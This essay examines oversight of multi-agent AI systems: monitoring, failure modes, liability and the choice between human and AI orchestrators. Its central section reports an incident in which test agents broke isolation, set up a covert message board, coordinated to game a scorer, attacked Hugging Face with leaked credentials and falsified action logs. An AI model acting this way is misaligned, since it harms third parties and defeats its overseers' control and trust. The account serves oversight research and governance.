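A firm can check whether its supervisors are paying attention by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. The firm could occasionally put last year's benchmark into a draft and see whether the account manager objects, with a safeguard to keep the draft from reaching the trustees. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Supervisors might then concentrate on the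 planted errors and overlook real ones that look different.

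## What can happen when agents coordinate with nobody watching?

Planted errors test whether a supervisor notices a bad draft, but a group of agents can also fail in ways that aren't visible in any single draft. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They study systems in which one organisation controls every agent, so the failures they list can happen without a hostile agent from outside.

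### How a group fails when its members don't

In a cascade, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. Suppose the worker collecting the pension fund's valuations takes one share price from the wrong day. The worker on task 2 does the arithmetic correctly and gets a return that is too high. The worker writing the cover letter attributes the high return to something plausible in the market commentary. Only the first worker made a mistake, but it is harder to spot because the report gives a believable reason for the incorrect return.

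Small error rates add up. If each of the five tasks before the email has a 95% chance of being right, and nobody checks them, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams suggested that an orchestrator that checks results can lower the risk.

One agent checking another's work helps less when both use the same model, because they share its blind spots. Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Both produce agreement on a wrong answer, but a firm can tell them apart by having the agents answer separately first. If the agents make the same error alone, the firm needs a different model or a person to do the checking. If they disagree until they read each other's answers, collecting all the answers before sharing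 any may be enough.

Agents can make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, or pursue conflicting goals. An agent told to keep a report short might cut the paragraph another agent added to explain a shortfall.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports more "dissociation" in groups of agents whose orchestrator was hidden from them than in groups with a visible leader. The main experiment used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an index based partly on keyword counts. In a separate review task, every group found at least one planted error, whether or not its orchestrator was hidden.

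A firm has less control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. The investment firm can rewrite its orchestrator's instructions, but not those of an agent at the fund's bank. If the two agents mislead each other, neither company may be able to fix the problem alone.

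In 2025, Reid and colleagues focused on unreliable agents because they thought most of the risk to organisations came from a lack of capability rather than deception. The main case since then involved very capable agents that deliberately broke their instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, without internet access. To measure their full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards in its commercial products.

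Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave notes for other agents. It could post them in an internal service that all the agents used to install software, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000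 messages and files.

The agents with impossible tasks soon shared a goal that nobody had given them, which was to make the scoring program pass them anyway. One agent with a large remaining budget became the group's orchestrator, though no person had appointed it. It divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it.

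On 10 July, an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents attacked the company, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They ran code inside its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

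Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A day later OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and Hugging Face had records of what happened on its servers, so the two companies linked the agents to the break-in partly by comparing stolen credentials. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of gap between organisations, although here a single company controlled all the agents.

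### Why so many agents joined

The agents spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have simply submitted the flags. Instead, they passed the mistaken belief on to one another, and hundreds of them acted on it for days.

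Sharing a model probably helped the agents coordinate. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because copies of the same model had written them.

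The agents also showed signs of conformity. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. One noted that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, few agents said they joined because others had. Of 100 that joined around the busiest hour, 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 joined to help the group. (An AI classified these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.) The group may have influenced agents earlier, when it settled on the scorer as the problem to solve.

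Some agents even gave up their own chances of success by running experiments that could crash their environment or make their task unsolvable, so that others could learn from the result. "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," one of them wrote. This is the opposite of the conflicting motives on Reid and colleagues' list, and of the behavior in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where capable models withheld information from their group. Once agents can talk to each other, a designer can't rely on each one sticking to its task to get a good score.

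The agents occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

None of the agents told a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling one. Some thought it wasn't their task, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. A firm can give its agents a way to reach a person and tell them to use it, but the incident doesn't show whether these agents would have used it.

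These agents were not harmless individually either. They knew they were breaking their instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common during the research model's training. It also thinks that training agents to cooperate through an official tool taught them to look for other channels when they lacked it. So the incident strongly supports the idea that a group can make individual faults more dangerous, but it is only weak evidence that safe agents can form a dangerous group. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached results that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

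### What closer supervision would have changed

People at OpenAI saw several warning signs before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with some weaknesses fixed, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

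Stopping the tests in June, or not restarting them in July, would probably have prevented the attack. People had already seen the message board, so the problem was not a lack of monitoring. But signs of hacking look normal in a hacking test, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were working together. Someone who knew about all three warnings and had the authority to stop the tests might have recognised the pattern. That is easier to say in hindsight, when these warnings have already been separated from all the harmless ones.

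Nobody could have read everything the agents did while they were running. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contain millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so even if each transcript were only that long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. Reading just the roughly 63,000 messages would have been much easier. At ten seconds each, they would take 175 hours, so two people on duty around the clock could have kept up on average, if they could understand the abbreviations. But a supervisor would have needed to find only one message to see that something was wrong, because agents working in isolation should not have been sending any.

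After the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved. It produced more than a thousand pages, made errors they didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

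Their account also leaves open how well OpenAI supervised its agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked for a review of only a limited period. The review was not meant to cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or its response, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### What only isolation or automatic monitoring could have done

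If each agent had used its own copy of the software service, they would have had no shared place to leave messages. This isolation works even when nobody is paying attention. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face late on a Friday evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Less than 12 hours later, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A supervisor who came back on Monday morning would have missed most of the attack.

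OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through weaknesses nobody had known about. It is now adding several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others.

Automatic monitoring could have raised the alarm at any hour. OpenAI says its current system, which checks agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has verified this claim, which concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied. The company also does not say how many false alarms the system produces.

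Monitoring actions alone would be less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their actions, though the investigators found only small, obvious tests. The agents tried to fool the scorer but made little effort to hide their reasoning, which would have made monitoring easier. Future models may not be so open, and Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

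An alert also has to lead to action. The one on 27 June reached people within OpenAI, but they saw no need to stop the test and let it continue. The company now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Similarly, if the investment firm's software detects workers exchanging messages outside the channel it gave them, it could hold the email to the trustees until the account manager has found out why.

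## Who answers for what a group of agents does?

Some errors will reach the trustees however carefully the account manager checks, and the trustees will want someone to answer for them. An AI orchestrator can't answer for these errors because it has no money for compensation, nobody can sue it, and the threat of dismissal gives it no reason to be more careful. One argument for human oversight is that a person therefore has to stay in charge of the agents, however well they coordinate.

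This argument holds however skilled the orchestrator is. Even if it had produced a thousand quarterly reports with fewer errors and more tact than any account manager, the trustees couldn't recover their money from it if the next report caused them a loss. Better training might improve its judgement, but would not give it a bank account or a legal duty to the trustees.

But the argument shows only that someone other than the agent has to answer for the report, not that they also have to coordinate the work.

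### Can a firm answer for decisions nobody reviewed?

Firms already answer for many decisions that no manager reviewed. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the example of a taxi company whose driver injures a pedestrian. Under US law, the pedestrian can sue the company as well as the driver, although nobody at the company approved the driver's actions. This rule, called vicarious liability, makes an employer answer for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, sometimes even when they depart from their instructions.

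The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the taxi company answers for a wrong that the driver committed, while an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong in that sense. Gabison and Xian also doubt that current agents can truly agree to act for someone, as agency law requires. They describe other ways a court could hold a company liable. It could find that the company chose an unsuitable agent or failed to supervise it properly. It could also treat the agent as a defective product and hold the maker liable, even if the maker was careful.

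A US court faced a simple version of this problem in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, where two lawyers had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm, and OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the lawyers owed the court accurate information.

A firm can also plan how it will answer for its agents' decisions without reviewing each one. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. No engineer approves individual password resets, but if one goes wrong, Dayos is still the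 one that decided to let agents do them, and it can change that decision.

Having a firm answer for what its agents do may not be enough when people want someone to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because it is unfair to blame their makers or users for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. One reply is that people can still deserve blame for using such a machine without adequate limits. Gabison and Xian leave moral responsibility aside, so their account of liability doesn't settle this dispute.

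For the quarterly report, the firm's responsibility is probably enough. The trustees need compensation for any loss and a reason to expect that the error won't happen again, and a firm can provide both. An employee facing dismissal may have a stronger claim to a decision by a person who has considered their case and could have decided otherwise. Even then, that person's role would be to make the decision, not to coordinate the agents that prepared the file.

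The reply depends on the firm being able to pay and to find out what went wrong. A small company with no insurance may be unable to compensate anyone. If several agents handled the work, the firm may not know which one made the mistake.

### From the account manager to the bank

Economists call a similar difficulty among people the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts for someone else. The agent may know things the principal doesn't, do things the principal can't see, or have different interests. For example, an investment manager might take large risks with a fund's money because the trustees bear the losses.

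People and firms that delegate work can ask for credentials, monitor the work or link pay to results. A bonus is unlikely to motivate an AI agent, so a firm has to rely more on testing and monitoring. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they acknowledge experiments in which models behaved deceptively. Making sure agents do what they were asked to do gets harder when they work for different organisations and don't know one another's objectives.

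Suppose the worker collecting valuations for the quarterly report gets them from an AI agent at the bank that holds the fund's assets. One price is a week old, so the report overstates the fund's return. The trustees rely on the report, keep a holding they had planned to sell, and lose $400,000.

| In the chain | What they can do | What they know | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager | Stop or send the report | What the trustees want, but not the age of the price | The investment firm, and perhaps the account manager |
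| Orchestrator | Assign and reject work | The plan and the workers' summaries | The investment firm |
| Worker | Request and read valuations | The price it received | The investment firm |
| Bank's agent | Release the fund's data | The price and its date | The bank |

The account manager has the most authority over the report but knows the least about the price. The bank's agent has the date but no information about the decision the trustees are about to base on the figure. The AI agents made all the decisions about the price, but only the companies and people around them can pay for the loss.

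Gabison and Xian point out that a person has less direct control over workers than over the orchestrator, and that the orchestrator may be able to manipulate what the person believes. They also argue that holding only the orchestrator liable would not improve the workers. In practice, the penalty would fall on a company, which would have a reason to improve the whole group only if it controlled every agent in it. The investment firm, for example, doesn't control the bank's agent.

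When a court can't separate the causes of a loss, it may hold each party liable for all of it. The trustees could then claim the full $400,000 from either the firm or the bank, but not both, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. Gabison and Xian invent a case in which a man orders the delivery of a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The delivery company's AI system hires two other companies through their own systems, and a drone drops the cake on a passer-by. She sues all three companies and the man, although no person took part in the arrangements between the companies.

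A common principle in the economics of law places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the pension fund's case, that might be the bank, which could send a date with every price, or the firm, whose software could reject old prices. The companies could agree in advance who checks the date and who pays if nobody checks it. Good records would help the firm show that it took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian warn that if a system is too opaque to explain, a court may infer carelessness from the harm alone.

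These are predictions about how US courts might apply existing rules, mostly based on invented cases. The paper also considers systems of up to tens of agents and describes much larger ones as unlikely to be widely used soon. By comparison, about 1,200 agents shared the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What to hand over with a task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that whoever takes on a delegated task should also receive clear authority, responsibility and limits, and an understanding of what the work is for. They propose several rules for doing this at each step.

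The first is that each agent should pass on only the permissions the next one needs. The account manager can let the orchestrator prepare the email to the trustees, but the worker collecting valuations only needs to read them. That worker then can't email anyone, even if something goes wrong with it.

Agents should also delegate only work whose result someone can check. If a task is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the orchestrator should keep splitting it until each part can be checked. This would suit the valuations, since a program can check the date of every price. It would work less well for the cover letter, because every part could pass while the whole letter still sounded like an excuse.

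Agents should report their checks back up the chain. The account manager can't inspect every agent the orchestrator uses, and may have no right to inspect the bank's. Under the proposal, the bank's agent would sign a statement giving the price and its date, the worker would check it, and the orchestrator would confirm that the worker had done so. The signatures would show who had claimed what, but a signed statement can still be wrong.

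Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. The researchers want agents to stop and challenge requests that are allowed but ambiguous in context. The worker might have asked whether "latest price" meant the latest one on file or yesterday's closing price.

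Their most direct answer to the problem of responsibility is a liability firebreak, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. In the example, the firebreak could be the point where the worker contacts the bank. If a contract makes the investment firm fully liable to the trustees for whatever the bank's agent supplies, the work continues. Otherwise, the account manager has to decide whether to use the bank's data.

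An AI agent can't accept liability in any useful sense unless a company or a fund of money backs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a deposit that they would lose if their work was bad, but someone has to provide the money. The firebreak is therefore an agreement between people or companies, even if software applies it. The paper doesn't test its proposed rules, so it gives no evidence of how often agents would stop or how much the extra checks would cost.

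Under the proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a person has to grant the original authority and respond when an agent asks for more, but doesn't have to assign the tasks. The paper also considers it unreasonable to expect users to audit distant agents in a long chain.

### The person who takes the blame

A firm can make someone formally responsible without giving them a real chance to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

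One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but Elish argued that blaming them drew attention away from the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying manually before they suddenly had to take over in a confusing emergency.

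The account manager could end up in the same position. Suppose the firm has them approve 50 reports a day, with three minutes for each. Every report shows a return but not the dates of the prices behind it. After the trustees lose $400,000, the firm blames the account manager for approving the report, even though the approval didn't make the outcome any safer.

A person blamed for a machine's error is not always in a crumple zone. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases before citing them, and they stood by the citations for weeks after the judge asked for copies. They had the time, knowledge and authority to correct the error, so it was fair to hold them responsible.

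In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Mateescu sets out conditions that would help distinguish the two cases. People should decide what they delegate, set limits to it, be able to reconstruct what the agents did and why, and have an effective way to refuse or reverse it. They should also stay involved enough in practice to be able to judge the work. Mateescu argues that delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it. The account manager with three minutes per report can't reconstruct what the agents did, so by these standards their approval does little to make the delegation legitimate.

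Ben Green makes a related criticism of the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, yet the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use. An agency or supplier can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Later evidence that reviewers miss most dangerous commands from a coding agent makes it more plausible that people often can't oversee AI agents as expected either.

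Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case. His criticism concerns governments, and a private firm has no equivalent public process. But the firm could still test whether account managers notice old prices before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

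Insisting on a human supervisor because someone has to be responsible can backfire. If the supervisor can't control the agents but will take the blame for them, the firm has less reason to fix the system. Holding the firm liable preserves that incentive, whether or not a person approved the report.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. This includes being able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or a similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Green's criticism applies here, because people who know about automation bias may still be unable to resist it.

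Article 14 does not generally require agents to wait for approval, so a person on the loop can be enough. A narrow exception applies to some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The summary in *Human oversight*, a page on the article by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, calls "human in the loop" a binding design requirement, which is true only if the phrase covers any arrangement in which a person can effectively intervene.

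Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include certain AI systems used in education, recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. A system that writes quarterly reports for a pension fund would not normally count as high-risk, although other laws govern what investment firms tell their clients. An orchestrator that also manages human staff could count, because the Act lists systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

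None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Companies that use high-risk systems will then also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That should make crumple zones less likely, provided regulators check whether overseers can use their authority in practice.

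Singapore's framework covers any organisation that deploys agents, but it is guidance, not law. The digital ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. But IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says the risks the framework covers are particularly relevant to organisations with sensitive data, including financial institutions.

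IMDA asks organisations to divide responsibility among the people who can affect the result. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. IMDA also recommends that every agent have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is linked to a supervising agent, someone still has to answer for the supervising agent.

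In an example similar to the quarterly report, the Singapore office of the accounting and consulting firm PwC uses three agents, working mostly in sequence, to draft research sections for internal reports. No one has to pass the work from one agent to the next, but several people have defined responsibilities. A single project owner answers for whether this is an appropriate use of AI and whether there is enough oversight. The technical team maintains the system and monitors changes to the models. Specialists check and correct each draft before anyone relies on it.

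IMDA goes further than Article 14 by recommending checkpoints before irreversible actions, such as emailing the trustees. It also advises organisations to audit whether approvals remain effective, for example by tracking how often and how quickly reviewers overrule the agents. Such audits come closer to the evidence Green wanted, although override rates are as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rates.

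Neither set of rules requires a person to orchestrate the agents. Article 14 requires people to be able to understand a high-risk system and intervene, but it doesn't say who must assign tasks within it. One of the three ordinary designs IMDA describes has a supervising agent that coordinates specialised agents. Under IMDA's guidance, an AI orchestrator could plan the pension fund's report, assign the work and check the results, but the account manager would still have to approve the email.

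## Must a person run the orchestration, or only parts of it?

Singapore's guidance would have the account manager approve the email, but the limits of AI agents might be a reason for a person to do much more. That argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents lack a capability, such as context-sensitive judgement.
2. Orchestration needs that capability.
3. People have it and can apply it while they supervise agents.
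4. So people must supervise the orchestration.

### What would defeat the argument

The evidence on intentions, originality and judgement supports only the claim that agents don't yet show these capabilities reliably enough for the job, not that they never will. The next model could overturn that claim, but tests would have to show that agents exercise the capability about as reliably as the people who would otherwise do the work, under the same conditions. High scores on fully specified tasks wouldn't be enough, because agents that do well on those can still fail when details are missing.

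Orchestration doesn't need the capability when the job doesn't call for it. The port of Bun, for example, needed little originality because the old program showed what the new one should do. A designer can also remove the need. If the software can't send an email without approval, the orchestrator doesn't have to judge whether it's a good time to send it.

People can have what the agents lack and still fail to supply it when they supervise. The account manager knows what would upset the trustees, but can't apply that knowledge to 50 reports a day. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, even though they were clearly dangerous. When supervision fails like this, the agents still lack what they need, so the firm has to arrange the supervision differently or keep agents away from the work.

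The argument also works only if all three premises are about the same capability. Agents may be poor at seeing which problems deserve attention, but sending the valuations to one worker and the market commentary to another doesn't require originality.

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that a person must run the whole orchestration. Selling a house takes legal knowledge, but the lawyer doesn't have to show the buyers round. The argument supports using a person only for the decisions that need the missing capability, and only if nothing else can supply it at a lower cost. The argument from responsibility has a similar limit, because a firm can answer for a report even if a person didn't assign every task in it.

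### The case for a human orchestrator

Alenezi argues for a human coordinator by describing how the software engineer's job is changing. Agents can now produce code easily, so the scarce skills are specifying what to build and why, checking the result, coordinating the agents and taking responsibility for what they do. A coordinator gives agents context, settles conflicts between them, divides up computing resources and makes sure their work serves the system's overall goals. No single arrangement of agents suits every task, so someone has to keep adapting it. In Alenezi's view, doing that well requires an understanding of the business, its users and its regulators, as well as ethical reasoning and judgment about acceptable risk.

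Some of this context is information that nobody has given the agents. Even a more capable orchestrator couldn't work out a firm's tolerance for risk, because the firm chooses it. Other items, such as sensing how a user will react, are skills. Alenezi treats both as inherently lacking in AI, but a person can write the information down once and leave the coordination to an agent.

Alenezi's paper reviews 23 studies and reports no new experiment. In one of the studies, people and AI working separately solved between 0.67% and 18.89% of complex tasks, and together they solved 31.11%. This suggests that people contribute, but not that they should coordinate the work. Alenezi also notes that most studies cover one person working with one AI system, so they provide little evidence about groups of agents.

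The paper's practical proposals are more modest than its argument, and describe something closer to a human in the loop than to a human orchestrator. Under these proposals, people set the goals and approve the system's design, security and release. Agents plan and carry out the work, and a software layer coordinates them.

Thoughtful Technologist's *Humans Aren't the Bottleneck*, an undated blog post, accepts that software should take over the mechanical parts of coordination, such as passing information between agents and noticing when two of them change the same thing, but argues that people should keep the judgement and accountability. For example, an orchestrator can detect that one agent has changed a database that another depends on. People should then decide whether to undo the change, adapt the second agent's work or rethink the project, because the choice depends on what the customer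 needs and how urgently.

The main concern in the post is that agents silently make incompatible assumptions. Each agent's work is fine on its own, so nobody discovers the conflict until someone combines the pieces. The two benchmarks in the quarterly report were such a conflict, but software caught it because someone had written a check for it. The strongest reason to have a person is therefore to notice conflicts that nobody foresaw.

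The post also cites Google, which removed its engineering managers in 2002 and brought them back within months, after requests from across the company had overwhelmed its founders. The example is a good reason to think groups need coordination, but it doesn't show that a person must provide it, because the founders weren't choosing between human and AI managers.

### The case for an AI orchestrator

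*Human Tool* makes the same kind of argument with the roles reversed. Large-scale coordination needs attention, memory and consistency, which are limited in people and which AI systems can supply. When the AI is better at the task, having a person coordinate slows the work down and may make it worse. The paper supports this with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. But in nearly all of those experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the results don't show that human coordination was the problem.

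In the paper's design, the AI leads and calls on a person much as it would call on a search engine. It does this when a task requires a human capability such as creativity, information such as private facts and preferences, or authority to make a decision. Beforehand, people fill in a questionnaire about what they know, what they can do and how much they want to decide themselves. In one sample profile, the user leaves most tasks to the AI but makes the major decisions.

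Thirty-two people tested the design. Half wrote story outlines and half planned trips, such as a three-day trip for four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria on a budget of $3,700. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the AI leading and one in an ordinary chat where the person led. Both versions used GPT-4o and had the same tools for the task.

| Average result | AI led | Person led |
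|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Comparisons won by stories, judged by 20 people | 61.1% | 37.1% |
| Mental effort reported by story writers | 70.6 | 87.9 |

All four differences were too large to attribute to chance. Travel planners also reported less effort when the AI led, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants said that in the ordinary chat they kept having to write prompts and check answers, which one called a "management burden". When the AI led, it mostly asked for their input when they had a real choice to make.

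The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leadership. The instructions for the AI-led version included the user's profile, a method for splitting up tasks and advice on conversation, including emoji use, so better questions may explain much of the gain. The AI also had no worker agents to coordinate, and it never had to wait hours for an answer because participants sat at their screens throughout. For most measures, the paper reports only significant results, so the advantage may have been less uniform than it looks. Some participants felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and the paper suggests adding light checkpoints to give them more control.

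Experiments in which an AI orchestrator ran a whole team have had mixed results. Masters and colleagues found that GPT-5 struggled to finish projects quickly while meeting their goals and constraints. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes a supply-chain game in which one AI team with an orchestrator had costs 67% below those of human teams, while another had costs 37% above them.

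### Seven decisions

Both sides want people to set the goals and approve the most consequential steps. They disagree about the decisions in between, which differ in what they require and in how easily someone can correct a mistake.

| Decision | What it needs most | Can someone reverse it? | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Knowing what the client wants; sometimes originality | Easily at first, at growing cost once work starts | A person, with proposals and questions from the AI orchestrator |
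| Approving the plan | Judgement about what the plan leaves out | Easily, until workers start | The AI orchestrator if the plan is familiar, a person if it is new |
| Assigning tasks | Knowing what each worker can do; writing clear briefs | Yes, by repeating the task | The AI orchestrator or an ordinary program |
| Monitoring | Constant attention; recognising what is unusual | Not if someone misses a warning of serious harm | Software and the AI orchestrator, with a person who can stop the run |
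| Settling conflicts | Facts in some cases, the client's priorities in others | Usually, until the report goes out | The AI orchestrator for facts, a person for priorities |
| Taking irreversible actions | Judgement and authority | No | A person |
| Accepting the result | Knowing what the report is for | Until someone relies on it | Software for the figures, a person for the purpose |

A person needs to set the goal, mainly because they know things the orchestrator may not and have the right to choose. An orchestrator can't find the trustees' complaint about excuses in a file that doesn't mention it. But it can help by asking what the trustees said last time, or by proposing several aims for the report.

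Approving the plan adds little when a report is the tenth with the same task graph. A program can compare the graph with last quarter's and show it to the account manager only if it has changed. The plan for a new kind of report deserves closer review, since a mistake is easy to correct before anyone has acted on it. People may also check a plan more carefully than a single command, as Claude Code's users seem to.

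Of all the parts of orchestration, assigning tasks is where AI's missing capabilities give the least reason to involve a person. AI orchestrators often choose the wrong worker, but there's no evidence that an account manager would know better which of 11 models is best at calculations. If a worker fails, the orchestrator can give the task to another.

Software is well suited to monitoring because it doesn't get tired, but someone has to be able to act on its alerts. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause the whole workflow, withdraw access to tools and undo actions that haven't yet taken effect. The person also has to understand what an alert means. At OpenAI, people saw the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

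Conflicts that look alike can need different people to resolve them. An orchestrator can look up which benchmark is named in the client's file, because that is a fact. But if the trustees changed benchmarks halfway through the quarter, the account manager should decide whether to print one index or both, because that requires judging what the trustees would find useful and fair.

An orchestrator can also change the goal while it appears to be fixing a problem. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents for research in machine-learning theory that guards against this. When a proof fails, the system works out whether the fault lies in one step, in the structure of the proof or in the theorem itself. It repairs a step or the structure directly. If the theorem has to change, the system starts a new branch and records how the new version relates to the original problem.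 In tests on nine parts of open problems, two runs produced candidate theorems that matched the original question. The other seven produced narrower or conditional results, which readers might have mistaken for solutions without that record.

The same could happen with the cover letter. If the orchestrator can't find a convincing explanation for three bad quarters and just lists the returns instead, it has replaced the goal with an easier one. It should tell the account manager about the change, even if the list is accurate and every check passes.

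Under this division, the account manager sets the goal, answers an occasional question about priorities, and reads the finished report once to accept it and release the email. Software checks the figures, and the orchestrator does the rest.

### When a checkpoint pays

A checkpoint takes time even when nothing is wrong, so a firm needs a way to decide where to put one. Review pays when:

$$e \times s \times L > c + b$$

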